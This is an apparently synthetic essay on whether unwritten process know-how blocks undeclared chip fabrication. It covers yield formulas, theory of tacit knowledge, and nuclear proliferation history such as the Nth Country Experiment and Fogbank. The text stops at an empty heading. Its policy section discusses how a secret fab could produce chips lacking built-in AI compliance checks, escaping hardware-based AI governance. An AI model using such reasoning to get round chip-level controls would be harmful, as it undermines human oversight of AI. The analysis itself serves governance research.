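# Tacit process knowledge as a barrier to secret chip fabs, and whether AI assistance erodes it

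## Chip yield, tacit knowledge and why a secret fab matters

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It needs costly machines, very pure materials, and practical knowledge of how to make several hundred delicate operations work together. Fabs write down part of that knowledge. Engineers learn the rest, which philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge, by running wafers themselves or from colleagues who have done so.

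The know-how matters for AI policy because some proposals would enforce rules on AI through mechanisms built into the chips that run it. A secret fab, built and run without the knowledge of those who monitor chip production, could make chips without those mechanisms. The likelihood of such a fab depends partly on how hard the know-how is to get. Some people think the know-how is a lasting barrier. Others think that published knowledge and bought equipment are enough, or that hired engineers bring the know-how with them. The newest view is that AI assistance removes the barrier because it can give advice that once came only from experienced people.

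### From wafer to chip

A fab turns a silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across, into chips by repeating a few operations many times. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) describe the cycle in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Deposition lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the whole wafer. In lithography, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, which works like a stencil. Developing the photoresist leaves a pattern of gaps in it. Etching removes the film under the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining photoresist. Doping adds small amounts of other elements to chosen areas of the silicon to change how well those areas conduct electricity. Along the way, the fab polishes the surface flat, cleans off residue and measures what it has made. The early rounds build the transistors, the tiny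 switches that do the computing, and the later rounds build the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each the area of one chip.

*Process Integration*, a page of lecture notes from Kiel University, lists about 400 steps for making a 16-megabit memory chip, a simple product by today's standards. They include 57 depositions, 73 etches, 19 rounds of lithography, 37 dedicated cleaning steps and 158 measurements. KLA, which sells inspection equipment, puts the number for current chips at more than a thousand. Engineers call the ordered list of steps the process flow, and the machine settings for any one step (gas flows, pressure, power, time) its recipe. A wafer would take weeks to get through the flow if nothing went wrong, but in practice it takes months.

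Good recipes for every step do not guarantee a good process, because each step changes the conditions for the next. For example, films tend to be uneven near the rim of a wafer, and many dies there fail. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of Berkeley course notes, calls this a difficult problem of process integration, the work of making the steps function together. To fix it, engineers have to tune the lithography, etching, deposition and polishing recipes together.

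### Two ways to lose dies

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The simplest way to see why it is hard to raise is to suppose that every step succeeds on the same fraction of dies and that the steps fail independently. With N steps and a success rate y at each, the final yield is y multiplied by itself N times:

Y = y^N

If 500 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, 61% of the dies work at the end. At 99% per step, which would be excellent in most trades, only 0.7% work. The Kiel notes point out that many steps, especially measurements, hardly affect yield, so an effective count of 200 may be more realistic for a 450-step process. With 200 steps, yield is 82% at 99.9% per step and 13% at 99%, which is higher but still leaves very little room for a mediocre step.

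In a real fab, dies fail because of systematic or random losses. Systematic losses come from the process itself. If an insulating film is too thin across the whole wafer, for example, every transistor under it fails, and a new process can yield no working chips at first. Random losses come from stray events in a process that works, such as a particle landing on one die. Systematic losses vary in degree and persist for years, so they also affect how many chips a fab makes. The usual shorthand, that systematic faults decide whether a fab makes chips and random defects decide how many, is therefore too simple.

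The best evidence for this in Leachman's notes is a survey that he and C. Neil Berglund ran in 2002 and 2003 at fabs belonging to five companies. They split the yield of eleven products into a systematic part and a random part, which multiply to give the total. Systematic losses were larger in eight of the eleven, though Leachman counts bursts of abnormal contamination as systematic, which raises their share. Yields also varied widely between companies. At the 180 nm process node (a node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a nominal size), one company had a yield of 82%, while another had 36% on a die less than half as large, which should have been easier to make. The two may have been at different points in the ramp, the climb from first wafers to stable yield. A similar gap appeared twenty years later among the most capable firms. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields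 of 10–20% for Samsung's 3 nm process and 60–80% for that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

### The yield formulas

Engineers have good mathematics for random defects. The basic formula is the Poisson model:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Here Y is the yield, A is the area of one die in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A·D is therefore the average number of chip-killing defects per die, and exp(−A·D) is the chance that a die has none, where exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the formula assumes that defects are points, that every defect causes a fault, and that the position of one defect doesn't affect the position of another.

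Die size matters as much as cleanliness in this formula. LibreTexts' *Yield* illustrates this with the same six defects on two wafers, one with 21 large dies and one with 40 small ones. Each wafer loses six dies, so the yield is 71% for the large dies and 85% for the small ones.

Defect densities also add up across steps. If step 1 contributes D₁, step 2 contributes D₂ and so on, the total D is their sum and the total yield is the product of the separate yields, as in the step-by-step calculation. A process of 500 steps at 99.9% each has an A·D of about 0.5. Leachman points out that this is useful because a fab can work out how much yield it would gain from cleaning up any single step.

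The Poisson model gives too low a yield for large dies, because real defects cluster. Several defects on one die kill it only once, and they leave other dies clean. Statisticians handle this by letting the defect density itself vary from place to place. If it varies according to a gamma distribution (a flexible bell-like curve that never goes below zero), averaging the Poisson formula over it gives the negative binomial model:

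Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

Y and A mean the same as before, D is now the average defect density, and α is the cluster parameter, with a small α meaning strong clustering. A fab can estimate α from its own defect counts as μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ is the mean number of defects per die and σ is the standard deviation. Without clustering, σ² equals μ, so α is infinite and the formula reduces to the Poisson formula. Leachman treats the two models as essentially the same once α reaches about 10, while *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* puts the point where clustering disappears at 4 or 5. The negative binomial model is one of the industry's standard choices, and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses it in its cost model for chips that combine several dies.

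The calculations below show where the two formulas differ. They use a small die of half a square centimetre and a large one of 8 square centimetres, about the size of a big AI processor.

| Defect density (per cm²) | Small die, Poisson | Small die, clustered (α = 2) | Large die, Poisson | Large die, clustered (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 45% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 79% | 2% | 11% |
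| 1.0 | 61% | 64% | 0.03% | 4% |

A fab with one defect per square centimetre could make small chips profitably. Of its large chips, one in 25 would work if defects cluster strongly, and about one in 3,000 if they do not.

None of this helps much with systematic losses. In *A Yield Model Incorporating Random and Systematic Yield Part I*, Melzner (2008), an engineer at the chip maker Infineon, wrote that the industry had had a mature method for random yield since the 1980s but nothing comparable for systematic loss. The causes are hard to find because most faults show up in electrical tests late in the flow, long after the step that caused them. According to *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, an IBM paper by Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), faults are hard to trace back because the flow combines a great many unlike processes and any two wafers may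 have different histories, since some go back for rework and all of them wait for different lengths of time between steps. Large faults also hide small ones. Leachman reports that many systematic losses had been there since the beginning of a process, but engineers found them only after removing something worse.

Some causes of yield differences are never identified. Fabs in the Leachman and Berglund survey found that several photomasks for the same chip gave different yields even though all were within specification, and the failures usually showed no pattern that would explain the difference. The written specification omitted something that affected yield, and nobody knew what it was.

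### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." A person can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to state the rules. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's study of nuclear weapons designers is the model for the argument that know-how is a lasting barrier. Their definitions, quoted in Carrigan (2007), *Learning to build the bomb*, are more useful for work on technology. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people cannot pass it on in documents.

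The two halves of that definition, "has not been" and "perhaps cannot be", are very different obstacles for someone trying to start a fab. The sociologist Harry Collins separated them. He wrote that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is", a remark Kiesling quotes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that there are three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

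Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, either because they have not thought to or, as the blog Commoncog notes in its summary of Collins, because they do not want to. Leachman's survey of fabs includes a good example. All but one of the companies had found that yield rose if every critical layer of a given wafer went through the same lithography machine, even though this made the factory less efficient. They could not link the gain to any particular kind of failure. Someone who had not worked there would have no reason to try this, but could learn it from a single sentence.

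Carrigan gives an example from another field of what can happen when a sentence of this sort is missing. Iran's first uranium centrifuges kept flying apart, and its engineers could not see why. The technicians had assembled the rotors with bare hands, and the traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a machine turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers found the answer by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. The case supports both sides, because the documents had left out something essential but a competent team recovered it fairly quickly.

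Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, like a tennis stroke. Fab workers once moved fragile two-inch wafers with tweezers. Machines now do most of this work, and Grunewald and Phenicie describe wafer fabrication as almost fully automated. The manual skill that remains is largely in maintenance, where technicians have to open a vacuum chamber, clean it and put it back together without leaving particles or a slight leak.

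Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, and a person acquires it only by taking part. In a fab, the closest equivalent is a working group's shared judgement about how far a measurement may drift before someone stops the line, or which odd patterns on a wafer deserve a week of an engineer's time. Writing such things down has limited effect. Every company in Leachman's survey had written guidelines, often long ones, to help chip designers avoid features that were hard to manufacture, and most of the companies thought their designers followed them poorly. The survey doesn't show whether this was because of the limits of written guidance or because designers simply neglected it.

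Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge is hard to put into words. If he is right, the strength of the barrier depends on how much of each kind a fab relies on. When most of a fab's secrets are things people could explain but haven't, others can learn them from a former employee who is willing to talk. A fab that runs on collective judgement is much harder to copy unless the whole group moves.

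### What else a fab needs

Know-how is one item on a longer list. Grunewald and Phenicie, writing about China's attempt to make AI chips without foreign suppliers, give the inputs to a chip industry as design software, equipment and materials, explicit knowledge, experienced people, and money. Four of these bear directly on a secret fab:

- Equipment. A full-size plant holds about 1,200 production tools, going by Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, and a further 1,500 machines for its utilities. Building one takes three to five years and roughly $10 billion. A secret fab could be far smaller, but it would still need machines for each type of step, and the most advanced lithography machines are under export control.
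- Materials. These include very pure wafers, photomasks, and specialised gases and chemicals, which a fab has to keep buying for as long as it runs.
- Explicit knowledge. A newcomer can get this through research, licences, reverse engineering or theft.
- Experienced people. Their tacit knowledge takes years to build up, though a newcomer can also hire them from abroad.

Equipment, money and know-how partly substitute for one another. Buying a machine can bring some know-how with it, because the supplier's engineers may install it with working recipes. Money can pay for more wafers to learn on. So know-how may not be the limiting barrier. If nobody can obtain a lithography machine unnoticed, it hardly matters how hard it is to learn to use one.

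### Why the question arises for AI

The most ambitious proposal for putting rules into chips comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they worry that neither good training nor testing can guarantee how a powerful AI system will behave, so they propose requiring mathematical proof. Software would have to be proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The hardware would check the proof and refuse to run anything that lacked one.

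The scheme relies on the fact that mathematical proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. One cited checker is about 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and a small trusted checker would reject any proof of a false claim, however capable the AI.

It is disputed whether anyone can write useful specifications for "safe" or prove that large AI systems meet them. Even if all of this works, the guarantee covers only the chips that contain the checker, and an ordinary processor will run whatever its owner loads onto it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this problem. They call for a global standard that all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow. They place chip factories and their supply chains next for protection after nuclear weapons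 and biological laboratories, and they include "rogue GPU creation" (GPUs are the processors that run most AI) among the things that physical security must prevent. To prevent it, they again propose hardware that checks for compliance before it acts, this time in the machines that make chips.

That works for factories whose owners install it, by choice or because their government requires it. It does nothing about a fab that no government knows of. Chips sold before the rule came in would also be a gap, but a finite one that shrinks as they wear out, whereas a secret fab could keep producing more. Less ambitious schemes, such as chips that run only with a valid licence, have the same gap. Anyone relying on any of these schemes therefore needs either a way to monitor chip production that would detect an undeclared fab, or a good reason to think that nobody could get one working.

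## The case that undocumented know-how is a lasting barrier

People who think know-how would stop a secret fab cite evidence from fabs and an analogy with nuclear weapons. The analogy is useful because several governments have tried to master that guarded technology from a distance, and scholars have studied the results.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) challenges the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. It argues that explicit knowledge hardly ever disappears once there are enough copies of it, but a skill decays when nobody practises it and dies out if its holders teach no one. Anyone who wants the skill back has to work it out again, because there was never a full set of instructions, and this may take as long as it did the first time.

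If designing weapons took only explicit knowledge, the common view that the ability cannot be lost would be right, since most of that knowledge has long been public. If it also took skill, a long enough break in the work, perhaps two generations, would leave people with diagrams they could not turn into weapons.

### What Los Alamos underestimated

The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943 with most of the physics in place. Some eminent physicists thought little else would be needed. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, saying the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. John Manley's staffing plan from that autumn provided for 43 people, including five secretaries.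 Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Most of the extra work was engineering. The physicists had expected to buy one major component from the armed forces, but nobody made one that met their requirements, so they designed it themselves. They had to learn to purify, cast and machine unfamiliar metals, which meant designing crucibles and furnaces too. In 1944 they found that nuclear material from the production reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples, and they had to abandon a planned design. When their mathematical treatment of one problem in fluid flow became too formal to be much use, Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience, supplied the physical intuition. The two sociologists wrote in a summary for the British newspaper The Independent that technological skill had turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics.

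Los Alamos is good evidence that published physics was not enough to build a bomb, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that historians had not examined the record with this question in mind. The surprise of 1944 came from a missing fact, which later programmes could read about.

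### Designers on their own judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By the 1980s the designers had simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines. They said these left out important physics, and one said the programs explained 95% of the phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. A test result within 25% of the predicted energy release was "pretty good". Designers covered the gap with what they called judgement, a sense of which results to trust and whether a small change in materials or temperature would matter.

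Nuclear weapons designers acquired their tacit knowledge by working for years beside people who already had it. A newcomer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. One interviewee thought that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty in the mid-1970s. Another tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Much of this knowledge is collective in Harry Collins's sense. Senior colleagues reviewed every proposal, and a design went into production only after the group had argued it through.

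Production depended on unwritten knowledge as well. According to an account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documentation was never exact enough to ensure replication, and people in the plants learned to fill the gaps. Parts often arrived with small nicks or scratches, and no rule specified which ones mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, judged 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system.

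The interviewees had an interest in this account, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the claim that judgement fades without testing supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the role of judgement was not denied by the minority who favoured a ban, or by the computer specialists, who had a motive to defend their programs. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons allow more error, so they may need less judgement.

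### What later programmes had to repeat

The spread of nuclear weapons offers a way to test whether undocumented skill matters without relying on anyone's testimony. If documents were enough, a country with the nuclear material and a good description of a bomb should have built one quickly. If skill mattered, the country would have had to repeat much of the original work, and even a deliberate copy would have differed somewhat from the original. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

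| Programme | Start | First test | Years taken | Had people from an earlier successful team | Began by copying an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet team a detailed description of an American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting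 industrial workers, and practical problems had forced it to depart from the design it meant to copy.

Even within one country, access to documents did not pass on the skill of designing nuclear weapons. Livermore opened in 1952 with the right to see all of Los Alamos's records, but few of its staff had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests failed, partly because Livermore had chosen to try new materials instead of copying Los Alamos.

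Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the closest case to a secret fab that buys its machines. From the mid-1970s Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant software and bought specialised equipment from companies in several Western countries. It still had no weapon by 1991, when war and then international inspectors ended the effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that calls the lack of skilled people the programme's "Achilles heel". However, the shortage of skill was not its only problem, because an Israeli air raid had disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981 and suppliers' governments had intercepted some of the equipment.

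First tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of the argument. The durations also don't measure how hard the design work was, because every country in the table was also learning to produce nuclear material, and they differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse for this reason to say how many months or years a weapon takes. A list of successful programmes also leaves out any that gave up, and these might have shown a stronger barrier.

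### Uninvention, with qualifications

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". People could build them again, but they would have to reinvent a good deal.

They qualified this in several ways. Later developers know that a bomb can be built, which spares them doubt and some dead ends. The Soviet team felt able to concentrate on one nuclear material because the Americans had shown that it worked. Skills also survive in neighbouring fields such as civil nuclear power, and machines now do work that once required experts. Finally, there may be a cruder route to a bomb that nobody has tried. The Los Alamos veteran Theodore Taylor once argued that there was, though he later co-wrote a more cautious analysis. The Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists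 without weapons experience worked on a design from open sources, also bears on whether such know-how is necessary.

With these qualifications, the remaining barrier is delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. If rebuilding an arsenal took years, intelligence agencies might detect the work before it was finished. The same reasoning applies to a secret fab. To be a barrier, a lack of know-how only has to delay the builders long enough for someone to notice them.

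Dennis drew much the same conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for intelligence analysts in a CIA journal. He argued that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. He calls this lack a "show slower". He relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for the history, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

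Dennis also describes how this kind of barrier wears away as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not get one working without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though Lawrence's group had published many papers on it. Companies now sell accelerators as finished products, including some for making chips. Laboratories that wanted to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once depended on a single technician with "golden hands", and today they buy a machine. Somebody still has to know how to use the equipment, though. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated the complete weapons plant that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan reportedly promised it, and thinks Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill.

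More recent work treats the loss of skill as something governments could bring about on purpose. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the loss of tacit knowledge, materials and institutions among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Weapons laboratories try to prevent the loss of knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devotes much of an issue of its magazine to how staff preserve and pass on what they know.

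### Fogbank, a process that its owners lost

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American stockpile, decided to make it again to renew a Navy warhead, but the original plant had closed. According to a Los Alamos journal article cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the agency had by then lost almost all its knowledge of how to make the material. The NNSA attributed the loss to the retirement of many of its experienced staff, according to a page of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Congressional auditors also blamed poor record-keeping.

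The weapons laboratories simultaneously pursued a new plant, small batches at an interim site, and a less hazardous substitute. The new plant cost $50 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. The delay to the warhead programme was serious.

The difficulty turned out to come from a missing impurity. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site and a weaker source than the others, gives the fullest explanation. The material needed an impurity produced by a substance in the original ingredients, and modern cleaning methods were removing that substance. According to the site, production resumed in 2008, eight years after the decision to restart.

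The old Fogbank process worked partly because its ingredients were less pure, but the original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered. If so, perfect records and a full staff of veterans might not have prevented the fault, because the makers could not have recorded or taught something they did not know. This complicates the usual account of Fogbank as a story about forgetting.

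The Fogbank case moderately supports the view that know-how is a lasting barrier. A wealthy state needed about eight years to repeat its own process for one material. But it succeeded, and the NNSA says the new product is at least as good as the old one. Nuclear Watch New Mexico is more sceptical. In *Curating the Stockpile*, it says that advocates of new warhead designs used the loss to argue for them, when Fogbank only needed some priority.

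### Similar machines, different results

Fabs offer more direct evidence. Robert Leachman, who wrote the Berkeley notes on yield, ran a wider comparison with his colleague David Hodges in the 1990s. Their *Benchmarking Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996) covered 28 fabs in the United States, Asia and Europe. The researchers compared performance over several years, visited the plants, and interviewed staff from machine operators to general managers. The fabs had very similar equipment, processes and products, but defect density, the output of the main machines, the time a wafer took to get through the fab and the speed of introducing new processes differed by factors of three to five.

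The yield formulas show how much such a gap could matter. Suppose one fab has 0.2 chip-killing defects per square centimetre and another has 1.0. With moderate clustering (α = 2), 31% of 8-square-centimetre dies work in the first fab and 4% in the second. For half-square-centimetre dies, the figures are 91% and 64%. The second fab would therefore get about 30% fewer working small chips per wafer, which its owner might survive, and nearly 90% fewer large ones, which could ruin the owner.

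Equipment alone evidently does not determine how well a fab performs. The know-how view predicts this, and it counts against the idea that buying the machines is enough. But all 28 fabs in Leachman and Hodges's study were in business, so even the worst had learned to make chips. The study is therefore better evidence about how many chips a fab makes than about whether it can make any. Leachman and Hodges also traced good performance to such things as information systems, the organisation of work and production control, and managers can learn a fair amount about these from reports, including theirs.

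### Copying without knowing why

Intel's rule for moving a process between fabs, called Copy Exactly, dates from the 1980s, when Craig Barrett, who later ran the company, led the recovery of its manufacturing. According to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025), Intel brings up a new process at one fab until the yield is high, then reproduces that line at its other fabs, including the equipment configurations and processing steps. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC has long had a version of the same strategy.

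A new fab under this rule copies even details that nobody has shown to matter, and engineers have to justify changes but not copying. This caution is reasonable because small risks add up across many details. If a new fab differs from its model in 100 small ways, and each difference has a 98% chance of being harmless, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. A team that made 100 sensible-looking changes would most likely have broken something, and would then have to find out which change had done it.

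Copy Exactly suggests that engineers can't say exactly which features of a working line produced its yield, at least when a process is new. Otherwise they could copy only those features. Another explanation is that copying a harmless detail costs less than proving it harmless. Both explanations are probably true, and either way a secret fab would not know which details it could safely ignore.

Weapons makers take a similar view of substitutions. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a warning that replacement materials are never exactly equivalent and improved parts often fail in new ways. Gusterson (2005) describes design teams at the weapons laboratories, after testing ended, who were frightened by the decision to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon. A secret fab would have to make many such substitutions. It might have to buy second-hand machines, or take gases and chemicals from whichever suppliers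 would not ask questions, so it could rarely match an existing line in every detail.

Copy Exactly is also evidence against the barrier in one respect, because a new Intel fab can reach good yields without anyone understanding everything that makes the original work. If a sufficiently complete copy carries the know-how with it, someone with the same machines and detailed records of a working line might not need to understand the tacit part. But Intel has the advantage of owning both fabs, and staff at the first can answer questions. The Soviet bomb designers tried copying from documents alone and found that they had to redo the work.

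### How far the comparison with bombs holds

Judgement mattered in bomb design partly because designers could rarely test their product and had little data. Full nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and each gave mainly an overall result from which designers had to infer what had happened inside. Instruments in the most useful places would have stopped the device from working. When the United States suspended testing for three years from 1958, confidence in computer predictions grew as experienced staff left. That confidence collapsed when a later test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing.

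Fabs produce plenty of data. A 300 mm wafer has room for more than a thousand dies of half a square centimetre, and electrical tests can show which of them work. Measurements also make up more than a third of the steps in the Kiel memory process. Engineers can change a recipe on half the wafers in a batch, compare the results with the other half, and repeat this as often as wafers and time allow. A process engineer can therefore often find out by experiment what a bomb designer had to judge by feel. This is the biggest weakness in the analogy, and it supports the view that a determined newcomer could learn.

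But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Bomb makers tested components repeatedly, and Los Alamos made more than 20,000 castings in 18 months for trials of one part. Fabs get some of their most important results only from electrical tests late in production.

A fab's steps also depend on one another more than the steps in building a bomb do. Workers can make many of a bomb's parts separately and inspect them before assembly, whereas every step in a fab acts on a wafer that all the earlier steps have altered. A flow of 400 steps contains about 80,000 pairs of steps. Most pairs don't interact, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones do, and a fault may arise only from a combination of three or four steps. Engineers can manage this problem with plentiful measurement, but the work is still slow.

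The two fields also differ in who holds the knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about a few dozen nuclear weapons designers whose skills could die with them. Chip making is a large commercial industry that constantly trains new engineers, and its equipment makers have a strong incentive to build know-how into their products. Uninvention needs a long break in the work, and no such break is in prospect for chips. The evidence that does apply to fabs is the record of countries acquiring a skill that others already had. In the documented cases, a determined state usually took four to nine years.

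The barrier may last longer for chips than for nuclear weapons. A bomb design that worked in 1950 would still work today, so a country that learns to make one has the essential skill permanently. Chip makers keep moving to new nodes, and they have to relearn much of what they know each time. Even the most experienced firms have struggled with this. American Affairs reports that Intel had continuing delays with its 10 nm process, and that by April 2024 outside factories were making about 30% of the silicon in its chips. The American firm GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nm. The article attributes most of this to cost and scale, since a large fab at the most advanced node now costs $20–30 billion, so know-how is only part of the explanation. A secret fab could avoid this relearning by using an older process, which more people know how to run and for which more of the know-how comes with the machines.

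## The case that published knowledge and bought equipment are enough

Someone building a secret fab would have good reason to choose an old process, for which the know-how barrier looks weakest. People who think the barrier is overstated point out that textbooks, papers and expired patents describe how to make the chips of the 1990s, and that commercial machines come with working recipes installed. On this view, a competent team with enough money would succeed without veterans, though it would ruin more wafers than an experienced team.

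The published record is large. The Kiel lecture notes alone set out a 400-step memory process, and patents go into more detail on single steps. A patent normally lasts twenty years from filing, so those filed before late 2006, when the 65 nm node was new, have expired. A secret fab could use newer ones too, since anyone can read a patent once it is published and the fab's owner would hardly worry about an infringement suit. The bigger limit is that the law requires a patent to explain the invention only well enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out, and a newcomer lacks that skill. Companies also tend to keep a recipe as a trade secret if rivals couldn't work it out from the finished chip.

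### Know-how that comes with the machine

Using a bought machine takes less know-how than working from a textbook. Stanford's *EE410 CMOS Process Documents* (2008), a handout for a course in which students make their own transistors, illustrates this. (CMOS is the standard kind of chip circuit, which pairs two types of transistor.) The machine that coats wafers with photoresist has stored programs for the usual jobs. A student who picks program 7 gets a film one micrometre thick without having to learn which spin speed produces it. Operators once aligned each layer by eye, but the lithography machine does it by shining a laser through marks on the photomask onto matching marks in the silicon. Its maker supplies a standard photomask for printing the first set of marks.

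Besides providing stored programs, the supplier usually sends engineers to install a paying customer's machine and show that it meets an agreed specification on test wafers, and sells a service contract afterwards. So for any one step, a buyer can start from a recipe that works.

But a supplier's recipe covers one step on the supplier's own test wafers, so the buyer still has to make the steps work together. The wide performance gaps between similarly equipped fabs in Leachman and Hodges's comparison suggest how much this can matter. A secret fab might also have to buy second-hand machines, which could come without their recipes or anyone to explain how they work.

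### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known test of whether published knowledge is enough is the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country would be next to get nuclear weapons. In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to learn whether a few capable physicists, with no knowledge of weapons and no access to secrets, could design a credible bomb. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank 1967) is the official account.

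David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work half-time, and Robert Selden, an army research associate, joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had finished their doctorates in 1964, on subjects unrelated to bombs. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics. Selden recalled that all he had known about explosives was that TNT was the name of one. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, describe the three as typical of the new physicists Livermore hired.

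They could read anything unclassified. When they wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they sent a written request to a committee, and laboratory staff returned the result. The staff could use only open information and were not to volunteer anything. Frank and his colleagues kept the three apart from Livermore's weapons designers, partly because they feared that a designer's reaction would give something away.

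The physicists submitted their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Nearly half of that effort went into writing things up. In April 1967 Livermore's staff tested the design by calculation and gave the physicists a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club".

Livermore judged the experiment a success. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a weapons designer told the three that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design for Frank's report were more reserved. Their computer programs, which the three had not been able to use, gave different results for some of the predicted figures, and they thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. They also thought the team had chosen its approach partly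 because it was the more interesting problem, whereas a government might have preferred quick results.

The obvious objection is that the physicists built nothing. The experiment's rules required them to assume that any material could be made in any shape, and excluded the production of nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi's history of Los Alamos is largely about the work that this assumption skips. For a fab, the same assumption would skip the entire problem, since a fab makes materials in particular shapes. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports the point about know-how for a basic design, but its rules prevented it from measuring how hard the weapon would be to build.

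The three also had the advantage of working with one of the world's best weapons laboratories. It supplied the answer when they asked for an experiment, so they did not have to wonder whether a surprising result was real or came from a badly run test. Newcomers using their own equipment would face that doubt regularly. On the other hand, Frank notes that the team, limited to written requests, missed out on ordinary argument with colleagues, which would have helped them.

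Even so, the result weakens the claim that such understanding has to pass from person to person. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years beside experienced people to become useful. The Livermore team reached a plausible basic design in much less time, mostly by reading and calculating. But they had trouble seeing in advance what they were missing, and they recalled that much of the problem was coming up with the right questions. Late in 1965 they thought they were a month or two from a final design, but they needed about another year.

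### Kemp on gas centrifuges

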